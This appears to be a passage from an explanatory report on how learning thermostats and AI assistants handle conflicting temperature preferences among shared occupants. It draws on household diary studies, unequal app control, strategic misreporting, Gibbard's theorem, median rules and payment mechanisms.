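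Separate zones can be set to suit different groups, but air and heat cross the boundaries between them. Erickson and Cerpa describe neighbouring rooms at 72 and 76 °F (about 22 and 24 °C), which use extra energy because heat passes through the wall. Their own energy saving came partly from room temperatures becoming more alike, so a building that gave every group its preferred temperature might save less.

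Rooms that look separate may also share equipment. One of the two complaints that the study's participants made directly to the researchers was about extreme temperatures in three areas served by a single air unit. The damper settings gave one room about 200 cubic feet of air per minute and the others about 50 each, an imbalance that better voting could not have fixed.

### Heating or cooling one person at a time

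A heated chair or a desk fan can remove the conflict without changing the temperature of the room much. If one person is comfortable at 19 to 21 °C and another at 23 to 25 °C, no thermostat setting suits both. If a heated chair makes the second person feel 3 °C warmer, that person will be comfortable in a room as cool as 20 °C, and any setting from 20 to 21 °C will suit both. The device has to offset at least the gap between the two comfort ranges, which is 2 °C here.

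In winter, it makes sense to set the room temperature for people who like it cool and warm the others individually. In summer, the room can be warmer and the people who feel hot can use fans. Both arrangements work because a device close to the body affects its user more than anyone else.

A personal heating device can be adjusted to its user, whereas a room thermostat cannot give two people different intensities of heat. *Heatables* (2025) tested a device that warms the ears with infrared light, in an office kept at about 17.5 °C, at least 5 °C below the usual comfort range in European offices. Before the experiment, the intensity was adjusted to the sensitivity of each person in the heating group.

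Personal devices also give a learning assistant much clearer evidence than a shared thermostat does. When someone turns up a heated chair, the adjustment shows who is cold, and nobody else has a reason to turn the chair down. A correction to a shared thermostat may instead be a reply to someone else's correction. The assistant could use the chair settings to choose a better room temperature, for example by raising the set-point when most chairs are on full.

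Some personal devices make one person more comfortable but create new conflicts. Erickson and Cerpa found four space heaters in the rooms they studied, rated at 1,000 to 1,500 watts. They estimated that such heaters could add about 7 per cent to the week's energy use in roughly a third of the zones. A space heater near the thermostat's sensor also warms the air there, so the central heating may switch off while people across the room are still cold.

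Cost is another limit, since every desk needs its own device and someone has to maintain it. People also move around, and a heated chair doesn't help someone standing at a kitchen counter. Occupants who disagree about opening a window or about humidity still have to share the result. A fan can make humid air feel less oppressive to one person, but a dehumidifier dries the air for everyone in the room.

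## How households settle disputes over temperature

Nicole Sintov, who studies household energy use, points out in Ohio State University's *How household occupants describe temperature discussions differs among men and women* that most homes have one thermostat and several occupants, who choose a setting "through some process of negotiation". Few homes have a formula for combining preferences or a controller that counts votes. A learning thermostat receives only the chosen setting, without information about how the occupants arrived at it.

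Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning), reviewed 541 studies of home heating from seven disciplines. They identify four tensions, including one between personalising heating for one person and negotiating it within a household. A model may predict one person's comfort accurately, but acting on that prediction may be impossible or unfair when people share rooms and a budget and have unequal access to the controls.

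The review cites three studies for its description of shared homes: *Thermostat wars?* by Sintov, White and Walpole (2019), *Who's In Control?* by Geeng and Roesner (2019), and a study of thermostats in shared workplaces. Only the first measured how disputes at home relate to thermostat use, so the size of the review is a poor guide to the strength of this finding.

### Two weeks of thermostat diaries

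In autumn 2017, research assistants went door to door in Columbus, Ohio, to recruit adults who lived with at least one other person. Every night for two weeks, participants reported whether anyone had adjusted the thermostat and described any discussion about the temperature. Of the 330 people who signed up, 112 provided enough data for the analysis, and their diary entries covered 1,413 days in total.

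Sintov and colleagues classified the discussions by whether people disagreed at the beginning and at the end. The last column of the table is calculated from their statistical models, which account for whether anyone at home was too hot or too cold that day. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Type of discussion | At the start | At the end | Days | Odds of a thermostat adjustment |
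|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Agreed | Agreed | 55 | 2.6 times as high |
| Compromise | Disagreed | Agreed | 58 | 2.3 times as high |
| Conflict | Disagreed | Disagreed | 31 | About a quarter as high |

Sintov and colleagues found fewer temperature adjustments after conflicts and more after agreements, the opposite of what they had expected. People often seem to have talked first and changed the setting once they had agreed.

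Discomfort made thermostat adjustments much more likely, so they were not especially rare even on conflict days. For a household with a 10 per cent chance of adjusting the thermostat on a comfortable day, the same model predicts a chance of about 65 per cent on an uncomfortable day without a conflict, but only about 32 per cent on an uncomfortable day with one. An assistant that counts corrections would therefore record many days with unresolved disputes as days when nothing was wrong. The data include only 31 conflict days, so the size of conflict's effect on adjustments is uncertain.

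### Who gets their way

Women in the study preferred warmth more strongly than men did, averaging 4.0 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale. They also reported discomfort on more days, an average of 0.77 against 0.21 over the two weeks. Both differences are moderate by the usual statistical standards (0.45 and 0.60 standard deviations).

Sintov and colleagues infer that the temperature in these homes suited men better. That is plausible, but they also cite earlier research in which women were satisfied with a narrower range of temperatures. Someone with a narrower range will be uncomfortable more often, even when the setting favours neither sex.

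Men and women also described their discussions differently. On a given day, a woman's odds of reporting an agreement were about a quarter of a man's, and her odds of reporting a compromise were about 60 per cent of his. Her odds of reporting a conflict were about a third higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. Each comparison leaves out everyone who never reported that type of discussion.

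One explanation is that people give way to men more often. Another is that a man and a woman might describe the same conversation differently, he as a compromise and she as an unresolved conflict. The study cannot separate these explanations because only one person from each household kept a diary. Sintov and colleagues tried to recruit pairs but failed. They also don't know who started each discussion. Their participants were unusually well off, and 79 per cent reported a household income above $100,000.

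The diaries show that households settle on a temperature in ways that a thermostat cannot record. If one person regularly gives way, the logged settings will look like the household's shared preference.

### The person who installs the thermostat

Anyone in a room can turn a dial on the wall, but a smart thermostat may also need an app, an account and a password, which one person usually sets up. *We Just Use What They Give Us* calls people who add new functions to a smart home "pilot users" and those who don't "passenger users". The study combined an online survey with hour-long interviews and found this division common in homes with several users. The interviews suggested that the home comes to reflect the pilot user's values, which makes it harder for passenger users to fit the devices into their own routines.

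Sometimes the software excludes one member of the household. *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) studied how people navigate the different ways of controlling a smart home. In the slides for the paper, one participant reports that their spouse cannot change any routine the participant adds in a particular manufacturer's app. This can happen without anyone in the home deciding that one partner should control the routines.

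Zeng and Roesner (2019) similarly warn in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* that people who install devices may restrict other residents, intentionally or not, even in homes without abuse. Korus-Du and colleagues cite Geeng and Roesner's study as evidence that unequal ownership of an app can divide a household into controlling and passive users. They also describe heating systems that treat the account holder as the whole household. For example, a thermostat that tracks one person's phone may turn the heating off when that person leaves, while someone else is still home.

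Unequal access to the thermostat is a different problem from the bias towards whoever corrects the temperature more often, which arises when both people can use the thermostat but one is readier to do so. Someone without access may be just as uncomfortable and just as willing to act, but unable to. Giving extra weight to people who rarely make corrections cannot help, because someone without access makes no corrections at all.

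### Heating as a means of coercion

The account holder can also use this control deliberately against a partner. Someone with the only password can turn the heating off from another building or remove the partner's access. The partner at home may not know whether a person or a fault turned the heating off. If the app records activity at home, the account holder can also use it to watch the partner.

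Such a home could look like an easy case to a learning assistant, because one user gives consistent instructions and nobody contradicts them. The assistant would learn to keep the room cold, and the coercion would continue even when the account holder did nothing.

A working wall control gives the person without the account some access, but it doesn't protect someone who is afraid to use it. An assistant that reports every change to the account holder could put that person in more danger. Better estimates of each person's comfort would not solve this problem, since the account holder may already know that their partner is cold.

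### Corrections that are not about comfort

Even when everyone in a home has equal access to the thermostat, a person may adjust it for reasons that have little to do with how warm they feel. In *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked people in 20 homes in Massachusetts and Colorado why they had just acted. They sent short phone surveys after thermostat changes and at random times, asking about any action in the past hour that might affect comfort, such as opening a window or changing clothes.

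Participants gave 220 explanations, and 118 of them described a reaction to being too hot or too cold. Pathak and colleagues conclude that 47 per cent were at least partly motivated by something else. The most common other categories were outdoor conditions (36), another person (19), routine (18) and practical aims such as hearing a video call (17). An explanation could fall into more than one category.

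The 47 per cent probably overstates how often people change the thermostat for non-thermal reasons. The figure covers every kind of action, and people who had just changed the thermostat gave fewer such reasons than people who answered at random times. Some of the explanations about outdoor conditions also mention heat or cold. The homes were self-selected, and the balance could be different in midwinter because the surveys took place in autumn.

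The 19 social explanations matter most for a shared home. One participant wrote only "Wife", and another wrote that others in the household would complain. Pathak and colleagues put an action in this category whenever another person prompted it, whatever that person's reason. An assistant that identifies who made each correction would still attribute the preference behind these corrections to the wrong person. If a man turns the heating up because his wife is cold, the assistant will learn that he likes warmth, and a controller that tracks each person's comfort may then count a warm room as benefiting him.

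Only one explanation mentioned money, but cost may still matter, because a household may decide once, in October, to keep the heating low and then follow that rule without thinking about the bill every evening. Korus-Du and colleagues describe household rules about when to heat, how much to spend and who may touch the thermostat. They also warn that low energy use, which an observer may mistake for successful conservation, can mean that a home is too cold for its occupants' health.

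People sometimes change the thermostat for reasons outside the home. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) uses thermostat data to examine how households responded to requests to save energy in an emergency. An assistant that mistook a lower setting on such a day for a change in preference could keep under-heating the home after the emergency ended.

An assistant can also draw the wrong conclusion from habit. The same study describes an ecobee thermostat feature that learns a household's usual behaviour. If someone normally gets home at six and turns the heating up, the thermostat may start warming the house at 5.45. This is useful to the person arriving, but the routine doesn't show whether someone who had been home all afternoon was already warm enough.

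### What silence can mean

An occupant who never touches the thermostat may be comfortable, may be deferring to someone else, or may have no access to it. Sintov and colleagues suggest that some women put on a sweater or endure the cold instead of negotiating, though they cannot test this with their data.

Going a long time without adjusting the thermostat can even be evidence that someone is uncomfortable. Comfortable people sometimes adjust it, perhaps because guests are coming or they are going to bed, but someone without access never does. Suppose an assistant starts with the following invented estimates for one occupant.

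| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance of no correction on a given day | Probability after 60 silent days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 80% | 95% | 42% |
| Deferring to someone else | 15% | 90% | Less than 1% |
| No access | 5% | 100% | 57% |

After two months without a correction, lack of access is the most likely explanation. The probability of deference falls almost to zero only because the example assumes that a deferential person still makes a correction on one day in ten. If a deferential person never corrected the temperature, the assistant could not use the 60 days without a correction to tell deference from lack of access.

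Most learning thermostats have no such list of explanations. A thermostat that loses a point for each correction counts all three people in the table as equally well served.

### One log and two households

A log can be ambiguous even when it contains regular corrections. Suppose that in each of two homes, an assistant heats the living room to 22 °C at six every evening. On seven evenings in a row, someone lowers the set-point to 19 °C soon afterwards, and nobody raises it again.

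| | First household | Second household |
|---|---|---|
| Both occupants are comfortable at | 18 to 20 °C | 22 to 24 °C |
| One occupant lowers the setting because | The room is too warm | Heating is expensive |
| The other leaves it alone because | 19 °C is comfortable | The first occupant pays the bill |

An assistant that takes every correction as a sign of discomfort will be almost certain that both households like a cool room. If nine in ten corrections go in the direction a person prefers, as assumed earlier, each downward correction multiplies the odds of a cool preference by nine, and seven multiply them by 9⁷, or nearly 4.8 million.

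Now suppose the assistant also considers that people who like warmth may be saving money, and that such people also make nine in ten of their corrections downward. Each correction is then equally likely in the two households, so a downward correction multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.9, which is 1. The odds stay the same however many corrections the log contains, so the assistant's conclusion depends entirely on what it assumed before it saw the log.

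If the assistant responds by heating the room only to 19 °C, the corrections stop in both homes and it gets a perfect score in each. In the second household, this is 3 °C below the range both people find comfortable. The one who pays may accept the discomfort in return for a smaller bill, in which case the assistant has satisfied that person's preferences without learning them. The other person may never have agreed to this. If heating later becomes cheaper, the assistant will keep the room at 19 °C until someone corrects it.

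The assistant could tell the households apart if heating were free for a week. The person in the first household would keep lowering the setting, while the person in the second would have no reason to. Asking both occupants would be quicker, as long as the question reaches the one who doesn't have the app.

Korus-Du and colleagues recommend shared permissions, feedback from several people and an explicit way to resolve conflicts. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Reef*, had already designed screens for a hypothetical thermostat that would estimate each person's comfort from wearable sensors and their feedback. They tested 15 prototypes with 11 participants. One shows the predicted comfort of everyone in the household. Another lowers the set-point for an evening after the user has been comfortable for several days. It tells the user about the change but doesn't ask first. If that prototype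 inferred comfort from a lack of corrections, it would make the second household even colder.

The screen that displays everyone's comfort could show that both people in the second household are cold, without either having to touch the thermostat. It would also show the discomfort of someone who had kept quiet to avoid an argument.

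## What happens when people misstate their preferences

A thermostat that averages people's requests rewards exaggeration. If one person asks for 20 °C, another who wants 24 °C can get it by asking for 28 °C. People may exaggerate without malice, because they see it as ordinary bargaining or have noticed that large requests work better than small ones.

Fickinger and colleagues analysed this kind of misreporting in two papers from 2020, a workshop paper in July and a revised version in December. In their multi-principal assistance game, each person i gives the shared assistant a demonstration τ_i, a sequence of situations and actions. The assistant observes all the demonstrations and then acts, aiming for the largest total of everyone's true rewards. (The definition also allows other aggregation rules.)

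Each person chooses the demonstration that maximises

E[ R_i(g(τ_i, τ_−i)) ]

where R_i is the person's private reward function, τ_−i stands for everyone else's demonstrations, and g is the procedure that turns demonstrations into the assistant's behaviour. A demonstration is worth only what it gets the assistant to do, so honesty has no advantage of its own.

### Gibbard's theorem

A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard rules out most attempts to solve this problem with a better learning procedure. Gibbard called a procedure "straightforward" if everyone has a best move that does not depend on what the others do. Under any other procedure, people sometimes do better by guessing what the others will do and adjusting their own moves.

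In 1973 Gibbard proved that when people may have any preferences, only two kinds of procedure without chance are straightforward: those in which one person decides and those with only two possible outcomes. In 1978 he extended the result to procedures that involve chance. Apart from some technical conditions, the straightforward ones are lotteries over procedures of these two kinds.

The theorem covers any process in which each person picks from a finite list of moves and the moves determine the outcome or its probabilities. The moves can be ballots or demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues point out that if the numbers of situations, actions and time-steps are finite, so is the number of possible demonstrations. Any learning algorithm that combines them is therefore a voting procedure in Gibbard's sense.

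Drawing a name each evening and letting that person set the thermostat would satisfy the theorem. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's request counts only when their name is drawn. But the room would be at either 20 °C or 24 °C each evening, even if both people would prefer a reliable 22 °C.

### How to pull an average

Many methods that learn from demonstrations use feature matching. A feature is something the assistant can count, such as how many minutes the heating is on. The method pools everyone's demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would lead the assistant to produce the same average counts.

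A strategic person can work backwards from this. If φ(τ) is the count in a demonstration, φ*_i is the count that person i wants from the assistant, and N is the number of people, the ideal demonstration has

φ(τ_i) = N φ*_i − Σ φ(τ_j)

where the sum is over everyone else. Suppose two people each demonstrate for an hour. One heats the room for 10 minutes, and the other wants the assistant to heat it for 30. An honest demonstration of 30 minutes would give an average of 20. A demonstration of 2 × 30 − 10 = 50 minutes gives exactly 30.

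The length of the demonstration limits how far a person can misstate their preferences. Someone who wanted 40 minutes would have to demonstrate 70, which does not fit into an hour. Fickinger and colleagues therefore searched for the possible demonstration closest to the ideal one. They showed that a computer can find it quickly, so the calculation is not hard enough to prevent manipulation. The strategic person must still know what the others will demonstrate, but people who live together often have a fair idea.

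The July paper tested the attack in a small simulation on a grid of 5 by 6 squares with three features. Each demonstration lasted 40 steps. The strategic person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the other person valued only the feature worth 0.9 to the strategic person, the strategic person did best by demonstrating honestly. When the other person valued only the feature worth 0 to the strategic person, their interests conflicted, and the search found a dishonest demonstration that gave the strategic person a better result than an honest one.

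### Making lies cost something

The calculation so far assumes that demonstrations cost nothing. In practice, a person often has to live with what they demonstrate. Fickinger and colleagues represent this by adding the reward from the demonstration itself, so that the person maximises

β R_i(τ_i) + E[ R_i(g(τ_i, τ_−i)) ]

The weight β sets how much the demonstration matters to the person compared with the assistant's later behaviour. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, and β is greater than M, nobody gains by demonstrating anything but a favourite. A dishonest demonstration loses at least one unit of reward, which counts for β, and the assistant's choice cannot repay more than M. (The paper applies the cap M to the reward for a single step. Over many steps a lie could gain more than that, so M has to cap the total.)

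When rewards are not whole numbers, β has to exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest difference in reward between a person's best option and any worse one. If M is 10 and a person values 24 °C at 10 and 24.5 °C at 9.9, γ is 0.1 and β has to exceed 100. Small exaggerations are the hardest to prevent because they reduce the person's own reward very little.

In the grid test, the strategic person became honest once β passed 100, and the total reward rose significantly. The search weighs β times the demonstration's reward against a squared distance between feature counts, which can run into the hundreds over 40 steps, so a β of 100 does not mean that a demonstration has to matter 100 times as much as what follows.

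Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the point with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its users. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks, partly by sending it extreme messages. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where an offensive message has consequences for the sender.

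Even a modest penalty for lying makes it less attractive. Suppose three people vote on three settings, the setting with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. One voter values the settings at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have split their votes between this voter's second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average. A vote for the second choice makes that setting win outright, which is worth 0.4, so the voter does better by lying. Now suppose the voter must also spend an evening at the setting they vote for, and that this evening matters as much as the result (β = 1). The honest vote is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the dishonest one 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80, so the voter does better by being honest.

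Across all possible sets of values that add up to 1, the share for which the best vote depends on the other voters falls from 1/3 at β = 0 to 1/9 at β = 1. The July paper instead gives 1/9 as the share that voters can exploit by announcing a preference but not by demonstrating it, which should be 2/9 by the December figures. Working through the voting rule confirms the December figures. At β = 0, a lie can help the voter if the second choice is worth more than 1/3. At β = 1, it can help only if twice the value of the second choice exceeds the value of the favourite plus 1/3.

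### Is a thermostat correction costly enough?

Someone who turns up a thermostat feels the result, so a correction has the kind of consequences that Fickinger and colleagues describe. But these may be too small to deter exaggeration. Suppose a person who wants 24 °C loses one point per hour for each degree the room is away from it. They lose 4 points by setting the room to 28 °C for an hour. If the assistant then keeps the room at 24 °C instead of 22 °C, they gain 2 points an hour and recover the loss in two hours. People therefore have a strong reason to exaggerate when an assistant learns for a week and then runs the heating all winter.

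If the room warms slowly, people can exaggerate without having to sit in an overheated room, because they can ask for 28 °C and turn the thermostat down when the room reaches 24 °C. An assistant would be harder to fool if it learned from the temperature at which people stopped the heating rather than the one they asked for. Someone who changes the setting by phone from somewhere else also avoids the discomfort.

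A dishonest correction also affects the other people in the room. In the game, each person's demonstration affects only that person until the assistant acts, but in a shared room the person who likes 20 °C also has to sit through the hour at 28 °C.

### What honest choices leave out

Demonstrations that require a sacrifice can make people show their favourite options honestly, but knowing those favourites is not enough to find the best joint option. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three options, which this report labels as temperatures.

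| | 20 °C | 22 °C | 24 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who likes it cool | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Person who likes it warm | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The sum rule favours 22 °C, but neither person would ever demonstrate that temperature. An assistant can learn the best option for one person from a single choice if that person always picks their favourite. But if it serves several people and learns only their favourites, it can keep losing reward at every step, however long it observes them.

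Fickinger and colleagues propose a procedure that draws out more information. The assistant lets people take turns choosing, and carries out a choice only if that person has not made it before. People who prefer to have good things early choose their favourite first, then their next favourite, and so reveal their full ranking. An option earns one point each time someone ranks it first, half a point for second place, a third for third place and so on. At the end, the assistant picks an option with probability proportional to its points. Half the time overall, it instead stops early and picks at random.

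The procedure's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the largest possible total reward to the total that the procedure achieves on average. With m options, the distortion grows no faster than √(m log m). Going from 10 options to 100 multiplies this bound by about 4.5.

The bound limits the worst case, but the procedure works poorly for the two people in the table. The settings 20 °C and 24 °C get 1⅓ points each, and 22 °C gets 1. With the random stops included, the assistant picks 22 °C about 30 per cent of the time and each of the others about 35 per cent. The best compromise, 22 °C, is the least likely result because a ranking does not show that both people find it nearly as good as their favourite.

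### The median is safe for a single temperature

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people may have any preferences. But with temperature, a person usually has one ideal and likes a setting less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. When everyone has them, there is a rule that nobody can exploit by misstating their preferences.

Suppose three people want a room at 20, 24 and 25 °C. If the assistant uses the mean of their stated preferences, honest answers give 23 °C, but the person who wants 20 °C can get exactly that by claiming 11 °C, since (11 + 24 + 25) / 3 = 20. If the assistant uses the median, the result is 24 °C whether that person claims 20 °C or 11 °C. They could change the median only by claiming more than 24 °C, which would make the room even warmer. Likewise, the person who wants 25 °C could change it only by claiming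 less than 24 °C, which would make the room colder. The person who wants 24 °C already has it.

Zhang, Lam and Wang applied this rule to comfort votes in *Strategy-proof Thermal Comfort Voting in Buildings* (2014), noting that earlier voting systems for buildings assumed that occupants voted honestly. One of their methods estimates each person's ideal temperature from their votes and sets the temperature to the median of these estimates. Another takes the median vote on the scale from cold to hot and uses a model of the whole group to convert it into a temperature. Under both methods, occupants can't gain by misreporting, provided that a colder vote never leads the system to infer a cooler ideal.

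Using the median solves the problem of lying, but it can still leave many people uncomfortable. In one comparison from a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the median of estimated ideals left 18 per cent of people dissatisfied, against 8 per cent under the best possible setting. Errors in the estimated ideals caused part of this gap. The researchers had chosen the spread of people's ideals to make a fixed 24.5 °C dissatisfy about 20 per cent, so the voting system was hardly better than leaving the thermostat alone. Its advantage shrank further as the number of people grew, because the median of a large group hardly varies.

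### With two people, the default often decides

Two people's votes have no middle one, so Zhang and colleagues choose between the two ideals at random. In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin found another solution, adding fixed votes that belong to nobody. With two people, one such default vote is enough to make a median.

| Default | Ideals | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 20 and 24 °C | 20 °C |
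| 21 °C | 20 and 24 °C | 21 °C |
| 22 °C | 20 and 24 °C | 22 °C |
| 26 °C | 20 and 24 °C | 24 °C |

The thermostat uses the default whenever it lies between the two ideals. Otherwise, the person whose ideal is closer to the default gets exactly what they want. A default of 22 °C looks like a fair compromise for this pair, but if the same thermostat served people who wanted 18 and 20 °C, it would always use 20 °C.

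The thermostat can't avoid this by choosing the default to suit the pair. If it moved the default to the midpoint of their stated ideals, it would be averaging again, and each person could shift the midpoint by exaggerating. Moulin proved that if a rule depends only on people's stated ideals, treats both people alike, never rewards misreporting, and never picks a setting that both would change in the same direction, it must choose the median of the two ideals and a fixed default. Whoever chooses that default, whether a manufacturer, a landlord or the flatmate who installed the thermostat, therefore settles many disputes in advance.

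### Humidity, activities and time

The median protects less well against misstated preferences when the assistant controls more than a single temperature at a single moment. If it also controls humidity, it could take the median preferred temperature and the median preferred humidity separately. This works if the temperature a person wants does not depend on the humidity, but most people want cooler air when it is humid.

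Suppose someone's overall ideal is 24 °C in dry air, but they prefer 22 °C when the air is humid. Their two flatmates both want humid air, so the median humidity will be high whatever this person reports. If the flatmates want 21 °C and 25 °C, the median temperature will be whatever this person asks for between those limits. Honestly reporting 24 °C leaves them too hot, so they do better by claiming 22 °C. Their best report therefore depends on what the flatmates report, which a straightforward procedure rules out.

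A person's preferences can have two peaks when different activities suit different temperatures. Someone might be equally happy exercising at 18 °C or watching a film at 23 °C, and lose one point for each degree the room is from the best temperature for the activity they choose. They lose nothing at 18 or 23 °C, but 2.5 points at 20.5 °C. This person should report 23 °C if the others want 20 and 25 °C, but 18 °C if the others want 15 and 19 °C. Fickinger and colleagues rejected single-peaked preferences as a general solution because rewards for real tasks often have several peaks.

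A controller that compensates people for past discomfort gives them a further reason to lie. In the earlier example of the worst-off rule in Zhao and Elmalaki's FinA, two people who wanted 67 and 77 °F got 73 °F. If the person who wants 67 °F claims to want 63 °F, the rule chooses 71 °F instead. The controller also records that person as 8 °F away from their ideal when they are only 4 °F away, so it will compensate them more next time.

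### Strategic answers in preference learning

Modern AI systems often learn from people who say which of two outcomes they prefer. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the system fits a reward function to the answers and then looks for behaviour that scores well on it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the people who answer want to influence the result.

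One example has two people and two features, which could be warmth and fresh air. One person values only warmth and the other values only fresh air. The assistant can choose moderate heating with the window ajar, which scores 1/2 on each feature, or more heating with the window shut, which scores 3/4 on warmth and 0 on fresh air. If both people answer honestly, the assistant opens the window, because the total reward is 1 rather than 3/4. If the person who values warmth pretends to dislike fresh air as much as they like warmth, the total for the open window appears to be only 1/2, so the assistant shuts it. The liar's reward then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other person's falls from 1/2 to 0.

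A single strategic person can do much more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, one person can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad, however many people there are. In their proof, this person exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

Ruling out such lies completely can also leave the group much worse off. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Gibbard's theorem to show that with k people, any method that never rewards misreporting may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total. For example, a method that lets one person decide can do very badly if everyone else wants the opposite. The bound is for the worst possible group, and a method could do much better with people who mostly agree.

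One proposed method only approximately removes the incentive to lie. It fits a separate reward function to each person's answers and takes the median of each feature's weight across people. To allow for uncertainty, it chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person answers, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The answers must also cover the full range of behaviour that a lie might bring about, not just the behaviour that would be best for the group.

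The loss from using the median instead of the mean shrinks as the number of people grows, so a household of two benefits little. Even in a large group, the loss is small only if the median preference is close to the average one. If 70 per cent of people want one thing and 30 per cent want another, the median is what the majority wants.

The method also assumes that the assistant can set every feature independently. That would be reasonable for a display's colour and volume, but a heating system cannot keep a room warm in winter without using energy. If occupants care about both warmth and the bill, the guarantee no longer applies.

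### Payments for telling the truth

The median doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If the person who wants 20 °C suffers five times as much per degree as the people who want 24 and 25 °C, the sum rule gives 20 °C, while the median is still 24 °C. But if the assistant asked how much each person minded, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. Economists usually address this by charging people for strong claims.

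The best-known scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. In its standard form, people state what each option is worth to them, the system chooses the option with the largest total, and each person pays for the loss their presence causes the others.

| Setting | Worth to the person who likes it cool | Worth to the person who likes it warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
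| 22 °C | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 24 °C | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The system chooses 22 °C. The person who likes it warm would have had 24 °C if alone, which is worth 8 to them, while 22 °C is worth 6. The person who likes it cool pays the difference of 2 and comes out 4 ahead. If they falsely claimed that 20 °C was worth 13 to them, the system would choose 20 °C. That setting is really worth 10 to them, but they would pay 8 for the other person's loss and come out only 2 ahead.

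Researchers have designed several schemes to encourage building occupants to report their preferences honestly. *Incentive compatible mechanism for coordinated temperature control in multi-occupant buildings* (Gupta, Kar and colleagues, 2015) describes one in which the operator provides a default level of comfort and occupants buy anything beyond it, at prices set so that self-interested people do best by being honest. In *Human-in-the-loop Thermal Management for Smart Buildings*, by Gupta and Kar, each occupant has a temperature range that causes no discomfort. Outside it, discomfort grows with the square of the distance, so being 3 °C outside the range counts nine times as much as being 1 °C outside. This gives people a strong incentive to misstate their range, and a price per degree of temperature change is meant to counter that incentive.

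In the VCG example, the person who likes it warm also pays 4, for a total of 6. That money must go to someone outside the room, because refunding it based on what people reported could give them a reason to lie again. *A Fair and Budget-Balanced Incentive Mechanism for Energy Management in Buildings* aims to make the payments balance. In its mechanism, occupants report only what they would pay to raise the temperature by one degree, lower it by one degree or leave it alone.

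People may not know how much a one-degree change in temperature is worth to them. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, therefore combined VCG payments with learning from comparisons. They proved that answering honestly is approximately each person's best strategy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for K comparisons per person. They tested the method in a simulation of a local electricity market in which users adjust their demand.

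### A trial of payments in a real office

In *smartSDH*, Konstantakopoulos, Hamilton and colleagues (2020) tested VCG payments for five months on 27 students who shared a university office in California. The students used a website to vote for lights at 33, 67 or 100 per cent of full brightness. They also stated how many points, from 0 to 100, they would give up to have their favourite setting instead of each of the others.

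Because participants could not leave the room to escape a setting they disliked, the researchers changed the scheme so that nobody would be worse off for taking part. The new scheme gave each person a base number of points instead of charging them, and subtracted the cost that the chosen setting imposed on the others. Points improved a person's chances in lotteries for gift cards worth $2,900 in total and counted towards free lunches for the whole group.

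In the study by Konstantakopoulos and colleagues, participants' satisfaction with the lighting fell from 3.44 out of 5 in the first seven weeks to about 2.95 afterwards, and their satisfaction with the rewards fell from 3.57 to about 3.2. Some participants said they were "too busy" to keep reporting their preferences. The study had no comparison group with ordinary lighting, so the payments may not have caused the decline. The researchers also could not check whether the votes were honest, because they did not know the participants' true preferences.

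The lottery also weakened the incentive for honesty. The theory assumes that a point is worth the same to a person no matter how many points the others have. In a lottery, a person's chances depend on their share of all the points, so they also benefit from reducing other people's points.

The lights used 35 per cent less energy than at full brightness. By the trial's own measure, leaving them at the middle setting would have saved 33 per cent without any votes or payments.

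### Objections to charging for comfort

Willingness to pay is a poor measure of need when people have different amounts of money. Two flatmates may be equally cold, but one offers £3 for a warmer evening and the other, who is short of money, offers only £1. A payment scheme then gives the richer person's discomfort three times the weight. Fickinger and colleagues excluded payments between people and the assistant from their analysis, and noted that unequal wealth makes it hard to infer how much something matters to people from what they will pay.

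Charging for comfort beyond a default also places the greatest burden on people whose health requires a warmer or cooler room. The operator who collects the payments might have a reason to choose an uncomfortable default.

Rewards avoid some of these problems. *Dynamic mechanism design for human-in-the-loop control of building energy consumption* (2019) replaces an earlier mechanism that charged occupants for comfort with one that pays them when their participation saves energy. In simulations, the new scheme reduced both discomfort and energy use compared with a standard heating policy. However, the reward is worth most to people with little money, who may accept a cold room to earn it.

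Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications, and a home is one of the harder places to use them. If one partner controls the money, the other may be unable to bid. If a couple share a bank account, payments between them cancel out, so neither loses money by exaggerating.

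## Learning from feedback pooled across people

Honest feedback can mislead an assistant that does not know who gave it. A wall thermostat detects that someone has turned the heating up, but not who. Companies that train chatbots on people's ratings usually pool those ratings without names. What an assistant learns from pooled feedback depends on whether the people who gave it want roughly the same thing.

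### Teachers who want nearly the same thing

Pooling works when people's differences are random variations on a shared preference. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study an assistant that watches many teachers, each behaving in the best way for their own reward function. A reward function here is a weighted sum of features, and the weights of teacher i are

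w_i = w* + η_i

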